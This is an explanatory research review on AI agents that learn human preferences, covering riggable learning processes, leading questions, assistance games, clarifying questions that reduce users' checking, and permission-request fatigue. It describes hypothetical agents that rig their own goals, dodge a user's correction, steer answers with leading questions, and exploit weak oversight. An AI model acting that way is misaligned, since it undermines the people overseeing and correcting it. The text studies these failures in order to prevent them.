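| They agree, but on which career is a coin toss | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
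| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| She will say "banker", he will say "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already settled and either parent can reveal it. If their answers are separate coin tosses, they may disagree, and then the child's goal depends on whom it asks. The child can't use this to get an easier goal, because it doesn't know who will say what.

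An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that aims for its own side to win, where a coin toss decides which side it plays. Before the toss, the program can reverse its goal, so that it aims for its own side to lose. The process is unriggable because the chance that the program will aim for White to win is 50% either way. But the program will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

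Armstrong's blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) shows that a careful procedure can be riggable even when a careless one is not. In its example, an agent has to find out whether people want cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. If the agent asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, the process is unriggable, though it picks the liar half the time. If the agent instead adopts an answer only once it is sure which guard is truthful, the process is riggable, because the agent can put off finding out for as long as it expects an unwelcome answer.

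### Accepting a certain loss

Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever goal the child ends up with.

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better for both goals. But the child asks the mother, because it will then be scored as a banker and get 9. If it asked the father, it would be scored as a doctor and get 1.

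Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its goals would make the best policy accept a certain loss like this one. A relabelling changes what the goals reward but not how answers lead to goals. Not every riggable agent wastes reward. If the penalty for asking the mother were 10, the child would get 0 from asking her, so it would ask the father. Only the size of the penalty prevents the loss here, whereas an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss, whatever its goals reward.

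An agent can also lose value by not asking at all. In a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes an agent that can either ask a person whether they want to try heroin or simply give it to them. If it asks, the person says no, and the agent concludes that asking was worth 1 and giving the drug would have been worth −1. If it gives the drug, the person's ecstatic reaction leads it to conclude that giving the drug was worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. Asking is better by both standards, but the agent gives the drug because it compares the 5 from giving it with the 1 from asking.

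### Walking to a parent

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 12 squares. The father is one step from the agent's starting point and the mother is two steps away in the other direction. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each goal half the weight.

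The researchers defined the mother's answer as the correct goal. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a "counterfactual" agent, which aims for whatever the mother would say if asked. Both learned by trial and error, and the table shows the value of the best policy in each case.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual agent |
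|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| One coin toss for both | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but it walks five steps instead of one to ask her because the rule gives full weight to banking only after she has answered.

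When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking them. Taking the money without asking counts as half right and scores 4.9, but after hearing "doctor" the agent could score at most 0.7. The agent is at 50% now and would be certain of "doctor" after asking either parent, which breaks the requirement that beliefs after an answer average to the current belief.

The case with separate coin tosses is the most relevant to someone whose time is short. The agent would score higher after hearing "banker", but the process is unriggable, so it can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. It asks the father only because he is closer, which saves two steps and adds 0.2 to its score. When the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong goal.

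Under the earlier value-of-information (VoI) rule, the agent would ask the mother instead. Without asking anyone, its best choice is the money, worth 5 on average before counting steps. A truthful answer from the mother raises this to 5.5, so her answer has a VoI of 0.5. The detour to reach her subtracts 0.4, so asking her is just worthwhile. The father's answer is unrelated to hers and has a VoI of zero. The standard agent in effect values his answer at 0.5 and makes a detour of 0.2 to get it. It ends up with half the 4.9 it would have averaged by taking the money without asking anyone.

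A flight agent could make the same mistake if the traveller takes hours to reply and the traveller's office replies at once. It can reasonably ask the office, as long as it treats the reply as evidence of what the traveller wants and estimates how often the office's answers differ from the traveller's wishes. The researchers designed the grid to display these failures, so it doesn't show how often they occur in real assistants.

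### The counterfactual remedy

The counterfactual agent is a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an agent whose goal is written on a note in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect what that goal is. If it must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. But if it must pursue what someone *would* have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own note doesn't change its goal.

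The method needs a default policy π₀, which the agent uses to work out its goal but doesn't have to follow. The probability of goal R in world μ is then

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

In the grid, the default is to walk straight to the mother. This default makes her the authority. If the default were to walk to the father, the same method would give his answer. The remedy stops the agent from choosing whom to believe, but leaves that choice to the designer. The designer also has to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking, which is harder outside a grid. The agent, in turn, has to predict correctly what would have happened under the default.

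Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the default. Suppose a flight agent's default is to ask one neutral question, but it also shows the traveller the fee for changing a cheap ticket. The traveller then asks for the flexible ticket. The fee is a good reason to switch, but the agent would go by what the traveller would have said without seeing it.

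Armstrong and colleagues also concede that if people can modify a learning process at run time, "it will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can usually affect whether and how they modify it. This is a serious limitation for a personal assistant, whose user expects to be able to tell it "forget what I told you yesterday".

Everitt and colleagues suggest partly avoiding this problem by having the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to prevent or cause a change. They illustrate a simpler version with an agent that starts with the mistaken goal of collecting rocks and can meet a user who will correct the goal to collecting diamonds. If the agent takes future corrections into account when planning, it avoids the user and collects rocks, but if it plans as if its goal will stay the same, it has no reason to avoid the user and collects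 diamonds as intended.

### When a VoI agent can rig its answers

The VoI methods in earlier sections are uninfluenceable as long as their assumptions hold. They treat the principal's preference as a fixed fact about the world and update on each answer by Bayes' rule. P(R | μ) is therefore 1 if R is the principal's preference in world μ and 0 otherwise. If questions take up too much of the principal's time, the agent may remain poorly informed, but this doesn't bias the conclusion it expects to reach.

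This changes if the wording affects the answer and the agent takes the answer at face value. Suppose the flight agent is 70% sure that its principal wants the cheap fare. People answer a neutral question correctly, but when the agent asks "Shall I get you the cheapest?", half of those who want the flexible ticket also say yes, so 85% say yes in all. The agent's average confidence that its principal wants the cheap fare is then 70% after the neutral question and 85% after the leading one, which makes the process riggable.

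The agent gains from this if the cheap fare is easier to book. Suppose, as before, that booking the cheap fare takes one step, booking the flexible fare takes six, and each step subtracts 0.5. A correct booking is then worth 9.5 for the cheap fare and 7 for the flexible one, while a cheap ticket for someone who wanted the flexible one is worth 1.5.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
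| Agent's own estimate | 8.75 | 9.13 |
| True average | 8.75 | 7.93 |

An agent that didn't expect the wording to matter would estimate 8.75 for both questions and have no reason to prefer the leading one. To steer deliberately, an agent has to predict the effect of the wording when it chooses a question and ignore that effect when it interprets the answer. This can happen if training rewards whatever wording leads to high scores while a fixed rule records the answers. Language-model agents whose stated probabilities break Bayes' rule, as described earlier, are also at risk of steering this way.

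If the agent accounts for the wording at both stages, it is only 82% sure of the cheap fare after a "yes" and certain of the flexible one after a "no". Its probability for the cheap fare again averages 70% across the two answers. Leaving out the booking steps, the leading question has a VoI of 1.2 and the neutral one 2.4, so the agent asks the neutral one.

Designers could also remove the agent's motive to ask leading questions by optimising it using a deliberately inaccurate model in which its outputs don't affect the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes proposals of this kind. A flight agent built this way could still ask a leading question by chance, and it would misread the answer unless it interpreted answers with a better model.

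The larger difficulty is knowing whether the response model is right. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent can't learn the model from its own data, because it never observes the true preference, so the designer has to specify the model. They add that even an uninfluenceable agent may have reason to extract information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Only the penalty for asking questions discourages the agent from taking up too much of the person's time.

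### Assistance games

Some researchers argue that rigging disappears if the agent's reward comes from what the person actually wants. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on the person's preference θ, which the assistant can't see. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write their joint score as

J = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

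where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The person's answers don't appear in J except as actions that give the assistant evidence about θ. Getting someone to say "cheap" doesn't make the cheap ticket any better for them, so the assistant gains nothing by it.

In an exchange with Armstrong in the blog post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), Shah argues that since the true reward is fixed, the best policy must be consistent with Bayes' rule and can't rig what it learns. Armstrong answers that some processes only look Bayesian. For example, an agent that starts at 50% for each of two goals and updates "according to what the programmer says" has a prior and an update rule, but it can rig the result by influencing the programmer.

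Armstrong also objects that people don't know their own reward function, and that different phrasings can lead them to opposite answers. An agent that assumes they do know it will have to infer a very strange preference to explain everything they say. Shah agrees that assistance games don't solve this, and claims only that an agent with the best policy won't rig its learning relative to the beliefs it started with. The designer still has to supply the response model, which is the hard part.

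A fixed reward can also give an agent a reason to influence people directly. Armstrong's example is a medical agent that is allowed to operate on a patient only with the patient's consent. If the operation would help, the agent will try to persuade the patient to agree, and it is hard to define which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

Assistance games can work well when the person has a definite goal. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player was aiming for. A simulated player completed 71% of the house in 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% in 158 with the assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. The assistant learned by watching instead of asking. In one game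 it built the walls too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. But each house was fixed in advance, so nothing the assistant did could change what the player wanted.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games. They too assume that the person can see the fact hidden from the assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still finding out which options they like. An assistant that modelled this learning helped with all four imperfect learning strategies tested, while one that assumed people already knew what they wanted could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

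### When the agent can change the preference

The leading question about the cheapest fare changed only what people said, but the earlier question "You won't need to change the ticket, will you?" may change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this influence on preferences by letting each action affect the person's next preference as well as the next situation.

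In the paper's example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the designer has to decide which preferences count. The paper compares eight ways of doing this, and the table shows five of them.

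| Preferences that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system converts Bob if it can make at least three recommendations |
| Those the person has at the end | The system converts Bob even if it can make only one |
| Those the person has at the start | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't aim to improve on how they would have developed |
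| All those the person could come to have | The system may be unable to do anything at all |

A system can still influence a person harmfully even if it goes by the preferences they would have had without it, which is close to Armstrong and colleagues' remedy. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike being one. Without the system, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. A system that goes by the preferences he would have had therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is now unhappy.

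The last option in the table allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could have. This rules out recommending any conspiracy theory to Bob, but it may rule out too little in the flight example. If having no ticket is worth 0, even someone who would have preferred the flexible ticket is better off with the cheap one, which is worth 2 to them. An agent could therefore ask the leading question, book the cheap fare and still meet the condition.

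Doing nothing is an awkward baseline for questions because a traveller who has never thought about changing the ticket may have no preference about it until somebody asks. The agent's influence then has to be measured against another question, such as one that states the price and conditions of both fares. Against that baseline, the leading question fails the test if the traveller would have chosen the flexible ticket after reading those details.

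## Clarifying questions and how closely people check the result

A question can also change what a person does after answering it. In most of the calculations so far, the agent's action is final, but in practice people who use an assistant usually see the result and can send it back if something is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people check the result less carefully after answering questions.

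People generally like assistants that ask clarifying questions. In a randomised, blinded comparison by Sayres, Hao and colleagues (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025), participants rated a health assistant that asked about their situation as more helpful, relevant and tailored than a baseline assistant. But such ratings don't show whether people checked the advice.

### Two questions and a planted fault

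Zheng and colleagues recruited 180 participants online and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds for cycling or arranging dinner for six friends. Every decision had three parts, each with one stated requirement and one preference that the instructions left open. For example, the installation part of the smart lock decision required the lock to be in place within a week, but participants could prefer to fit it themselves or have someone else do it.

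Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each about the open preference in one part, and then got a recommendation based on their answers. Where the assistant asked no question, it recommended one of the two options at random.

Each participant received three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each breached one. For people who had answered questions, one breach was in a part that a question had covered and the other was in the part that none had. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might get a recommendation to do so with a mounting bracket that took two weeks to arrive, which followed their answer but missed the deadline.

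The requirements stayed on the screen next to the recommendation, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two, but many missed it. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a breached requirement and only one identified a factual error. In the main experiment, every breach appeared equally often in a part that a question had covered and in one that it hadn't, so differences between the two parts can't come from some breaches being easier to spot.

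### Shorter checks and more acceptance

The table compares the two groups. Review time runs from the end of the recommendation until the participant moved on to evaluate it. Evaluation time covers deciding what to change and writing any request.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean review time | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Mean evaluation time | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | Yes |
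| Accepted unchanged: all recommendations | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged: correct ones | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged: faulty ones | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

Review time was also shorter for correct recommendations (53.3 seconds instead of 75.5), so the time the other group spent dealing with faults doesn't fully explain the difference.

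Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged if the fault was in a part the questions had covered, and 43% if it was elsewhere. The rate was 39% in the group that got no questions. The increase in acceptance therefore came almost entirely from faults in the parts the assistant had asked about. People spent about as long reviewing both kinds of faulty recommendation, but the timings don't show which paragraphs they read carefully.

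The questions didn't clearly make people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The acceptance rate was 22 percentage points higher for correct recommendations than for faulty ones without questions, and 24 points higher with them. The questions made people more willing to accept both kinds, and whether this does harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one recommendation in ten were faulty, then for every 100 recommendations, the questions would raise the number of correct ones accepted from 55 to 68 and the number of faulty ones accepted from 3.9 to 5.2. That seems reasonable for earbuds but might not be for medical treatment.

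The experiment is too small for its null results to rule out an effect. The share of participants who said they had noticed the fault was ten percentage points lower after clarifying questions (p = 0.075), and the researchers say a larger sample might show a real difference. Participants read an explanation of the fault before saying whether they had noticed it, so some may have wrongly remembered noticing it.

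General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups either, although 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that whether people check an AI's answer depends mainly on views they already hold, such as their trust in chatbots, and not on the answer itself. Random assignment should have spread those views evenly between the two groups. So the questions probably affected how finished this task seemed more than they affected people's opinion of the assistant.

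People who said they had suspected a problem without identifying it kept the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Even those who said they had noticed the specific fault kept the paragraph 24% of the time.

### Feeling understood or getting a better answer

Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on *grounding*, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. Someone who sees their answer to a question reflected in the recommendation may feel that this part of the task is settled. Participants who had answered questions rated the assistant higher for understanding what mattered to them (5.4 compared with 4.9 out of 7) and reported less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7). But the assistant may still get facts such as the delivery date wrong, even if it understands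 who will fit the lock.

Another explanation is that the recommendations fit better. Participants asked for a different option as a matter of taste in 19% of cases without clarifying questions and 11% with them. Better fit probably accounts for some of the extra acceptance, and that part is a benefit.

Better fit explains less of the gap between 60% and 43%. Both kinds of faulty recommendation had two parts that followed the participant's answers and one part chosen at random, so a participant who disliked the random option had the same reason to reject either. Fit could still have had an indirect effect if people skimmed a paragraph because it matched their answer, or tolerated its fault because they liked the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate this effect from that of feeling understood. A later experiment could separate the two by adding one group that answers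 questions but gets random options, and another that gets options matching preferences it gave in a survey weeks earlier.

People may also value a recommendation more because they have put effort into it. This seems unlikely to be the main cause here, since few participants found the questions an effort (2.8 out of 7 on average). Other studies don't agree on what effort does:

- Gretzel and Fesenmaier (2006), in *Persuasion in Recommender Systems*, found that people used the length and effort of the questioning, along with its relevance and transparency, as cues to its value. This affected how well they thought the recommendation fitted them.
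- Tsekouras and Li (2015), in *The dual role of perceived effort in personalized recommendations*, found that people thought less of a recommendation system when they had to make more effort themselves, though less so when the system also seemed to be working hard.
- Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, had 46 people write essays with AI suggestions. Those whose suggestions came only from passages they had highlighted did more highlighting but edited the AI's text less, and felt less ownership of the essay. So people can put in more work beforehand and check less afterwards without becoming more attached to the result.

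The shorter review times could have two simpler explanations. Participants may have read the recommendation faster because the questions had already introduced some of the options. They were also earning a fixed fee and may have planned to spend roughly a set time on each decision, including the questions. Neither explains why they accepted more faults in the parts the questions had covered.

The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance, the choices were hypothetical, and each participant used the assistant only once, typically for 17 minutes. People might check more carefully if they were spending their own money. On the other hand, the researchers told participants to compare each recommendation with the requirements, and real assistants seldom tell users to do this. Two-thirds of the recommendations were faulty, and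 someone who used such an assistant every day would probably learn to check it.

### Permission requests that people hardly read

Some questions ask a person to check the work by answering. Programming agents, for example, often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A developer who approves without reading has given a convenient answer, because it takes a second and lets the work continue.

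For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the code.

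In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention if people recognise the risky requests. But the figures are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and people may well overestimate how carefully they read.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But when the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. Anthropic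 published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers with something to lose.

If the figures are roughly right, approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and people approve all the safe ones. If they approve dangerous commands at the testers' average rate, approval lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to 0.87%. At the testers' rate after 50 requests, the probability falls only to 0.95%. An agent that models people as careful readers would greatly overestimate the value of asking.

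Approval is also poor evidence of what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines, so an agent shouldn't treat them as permission to do the same thing in future without asking. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely because plans come up less often and concern something they care about, though plans probably also contain more to disagree with.

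The person answering the agent's questions is sometimes supposed to be protecting someone else's interests. A developer, for example, may have good reason to approve quickly if others bear most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check its output. It shows that the worker can gain by delegating more and checking less even when this leaves the employer worse off.

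### Adding later checks to the calculation

Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use cost terms that cover only the burden of the question itself, not its effect on later checking. If people check less after answering, a full calculation needs to include both the time they save and the faults they miss.

Let ε₀ be the probability that the result contains a fault if the agent asks nothing, and d₀ the probability that the person catches such a fault. Let K₀ be the burden of checking, and ε_q, d_q and K_q the same quantities after question q. If an uncaught fault causes a loss D, the net value of asking is

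VoI(q) − c + (K₀ − K_q) − D [ε_q(1 − d_q) − ε₀(1 − d₀)].

The first two terms are the usual rule, where VoI(q) measures how much better the agent can match the person's preferences. The third is the value of the time saved on checking. The last is the expected loss from any additional uncaught faults, meaning breaches of something the person had already specified.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives rough values for d. Participants marked the faulty paragraph for changes 43% of the time when they were asked no questions, and 28% of the time when a question had covered that part. These numbers are only illustrative, because some participants wanted changes for other reasons and the overall difference between the two groups on this measure wasn't statistically significant.

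The flight agent's question about the fare has a VoI of 2.4 and a cost of 1. Suppose the traveller has also said that they must land before noon to get to a wedding. A ticket that misses this deadline causes a loss of 100 if nobody notices, and the shorter check saves the traveller 0.3. If the question doesn't change how often the agent gets the arrival time wrong, the added loss is 100 × 0.15 × ε₀.

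| How often the ticket misses the deadline | Added loss from less checking | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 3.00 | −1.30 |

A reliable agent can therefore ignore the extra term, but an unreliable one may do harm by asking a useful question.

Checking less is reasonable if the question also makes faults rarer. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker gains less from checking when the AI is more reliable. At the detection rates above, a question would have to make faults about 21% rarer to keep the number of uncaught faults the same. In the experiment, faults were just as common after questions as without them, so participants did not have this reason to check less.

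The agent can ask questions and still guard against the person checking the result less closely. It knows which parts of the result its questions covered, so it can check those parts against the stated requirements again before showing them. If this removed half the faults, the agent in the last row of the table would move to the row above and should ask after all. Zheng and colleagues recommend this second check, which takes none of the traveller's time. They also suggest asking people to compare the result with their requirements, but that adds another interruption, and if the request came every time, people might start clicking through it as they do with permission requests.

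Leaving out the term could also distort training. If developers count unchanged acceptance as success, the rise from 39% to 52% for faulty recommendations will look like an improvement. An agent could then learn to ask questions whose answers it doesn't need, because people who have answered a question are easier to satisfy. The questions might not even have to be good. *Consumer Responses to Preference Elicitation Processes in Destination Recommendation Systems* (Gretzel, 2004) studied 401 people who used a website that recommended spring break destinations. The content of the site's questions had little effect on how people judged the recommendation, while the form of the questions, and to some extent their number, had small effects.

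An agent can't easily learn d_q from ordinary use, because its records contain the faults that people caught but not the ones they missed. Developers would have to plant known faults in a separate test, as Zheng and colleagues did, and repeat the test with people who have used the agent long enough to form habits.

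## Kidney patients compared again: how stable the answers are

Participants in the experiment on clarifying questions answered each question once, as people do with most agents and surveys. An agent that later uses an answer assumes that the person would still give it. In some of the most direct tests of this assumption, participants say which of two patients should get a kidney, a question that few people ever face.

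There are not enough donated kidneys for everyone who needs one. Some researchers propose allocating them with software that follows the moral judgements of doctors, patients or the public. Such software usually learns those judgements from a survey that each person takes once.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people take such a survey up to ten times in two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make these pairs harder to recognise.

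In Study One, patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their past crimes. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the 19 who gave at least 300 answers. In Study Two, they recruited 82 people and analysed 52. Patients now had five features, and each repeated pair appeared twice per session.

In one pair from Study Two, patient A is of normal weight, has two elderly dependents and has waited five years. A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and could then work 10 hours a week. Patient B is overweight, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, and would gain 20 years and could work 30 hours a week. About 63% of all answers favoured A.

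Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice. The table shows the results of Study Two.

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers matching the person's usual choice | Mean time, usual answers | Mean time, unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial: the pair above | 63% | 85.8% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
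| Controversial: second pair | 53% | 86.4% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| Controversial: third pair | 72% | 87.9% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |
| Three uncontroversial pairs | over 99% | 99.0–99.6% | | |

In Study One, only one pair divided people as much as the researchers had intended, and 10% of the answers to that pair differed from the person's usual answer. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10–18% of the time, but the paper's results for individual pairs range from 10% to 14%.

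Some people were much more consistent than others. On each controversial pair in Study Two, between 15 and 23 people always chose the same patient, while three or four chose neither patient as much as 60% of the time. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

This measure makes people look somewhat more stable than they are, because even someone who tossed a coin every time would have a "usual" choice. On average, they would match it 59% of the time over 20 showings of a pair, and 66% over six.

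### Close calls, not hurried ones

People took longer over their unusual answers, as the table shows, which suggests that they didn't change their answers because they were rushing. Few of these answers can have been accidental either. Participants in Study Two saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs.

The difficulty of the choice explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then calculated the gap between the two patients' total scores. Answers on the controversial pairs were less stable when the scores were closer, as the logistic response model predicts. The correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43.

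This is fairly reassuring for an agent that acts for one person, because a traveller who wavers between two tickets probably loses little if the agent books the wrong one. But when someone is indifferent between two kidney patients, a mistake can still do harm, because the choice is a matter of life and death for both patients.

Boerstler and colleagues also point out that answers to difficult pairs reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. An agent can get steadier answers by asking only easy questions, but those answers won't settle a decision that depends on a close trade-off.

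### Comparing one session with another

The repeated pairs made up only a small part of each session. To use the other answers too, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. In Study Two, such models did so for 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. People therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people.

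That comparison exaggerates how much people changed. Each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement in the real data could therefore come from the small number of answers per session.

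In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight features per patient and up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 of these completed all five, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

Six pairs again appeared twice in every session. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four, the features were evenly divided. By Boerstler and colleagues' definition, average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, and it was higher for the evenly divided pairs. People also tended to give less stable answers if they found a pair difficult, used many features or took longer to respond.

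Keswani and colleagues then measured how well the models of a person's sessions agreed, after removing the agreement expected by chance:

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs (p_obs) and would agree on 50% by chance (p_exp), MS is 0.6. This score tended to be lower for sessions that were further apart in time, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Independent errors around a fixed preference wouldn't produce this correlation, because sessions a week apart would then agree as well as sessions two days apart. So something other than noise seems to have changed for at least some people.

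### Simplifying, wavering and changing one's mind

To find out what changed, Keswani and colleagues estimated how many features each person relied on in each session by applying the entropy formula to the features' shares of influence on the model's predictions. The result is zero if one feature has all the influence and highest if all eight have equal influence. They also split participants at the median, once by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and once by how well their session models agreed.

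| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Started with few features and relied on even fewer |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features, but their weights shifted |

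People who answered the repeated pairs consistently were therefore simplifying their reasoning. They increasingly based their choices on the feature that mattered most to them, which can change their answers to many other pairs. The 153 people in the last row didn't simplify, and they answered faster than the 55 in the row above. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this group judged each pair on its own or answered partly at random.

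The evidence for shifting weights in that last group is hard to interpret. The researchers added up the changes from session to session, so the total could only grow, and its correlation with the session number (0.74) had to be positive. Random answers would also make the estimated weights vary from session to session, because each session provided so few answers.

An agent should respond differently to noisy answers than to a real change of mind, and confusing the two can lead it to the wrong decision. Suppose a traveller answers the fare question "cheap" on three trips and then "flexible" on two. Each answer is right 85% of the time, and before asking anything the agent was 70% sure that the traveller wanted the cheap fare. If the preference never changed, the agent should now be 93% sure.

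Now suppose the traveller started a new job after the third trip, which may have changed their preference. If the agent goes back to being 70% sure of the cheap fare at that point, only the last two answers count, and it should end up 93% sure of the flexible fare. An agent that dismisses real changes as noise will keep buying tickets that suited the old job, but one that takes every inconsistent answer as a change in preference will give too much weight to the traveller's latest slip.

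Simplification is harder to classify. Keswani and colleagues say that it may come from mental fatigue, in which case an agent should trust the earlier answers, given when people still considered everything on the screen. Or people may have worked out what mattered to them as they went along, in which case the later answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that an agent also needs to know people's reasons.

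However, the reasons people state can also be inaccurate. In the same study, the people with the most stable answers relied on few features but tended to report that more features mattered.

Less stable people were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for those who were more stable on both. In three of four tests, the error for the less stable group also grew with the number of questions since training. Training one model on everybody's answers didn't help, since it did worse than the individual models for all four groups.

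### Films and risks

Rating films is a more familiar task than allocating a kidney. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked people to rate the same films more than once. The root-mean-square difference between a person's ratings of the same film, an average that gives large differences more weight, was 0.56 to 0.82 stars. If each rating is a fixed taste plus an independent error, the difference between two ratings contains two errors, so a single rating is typically off by less, 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

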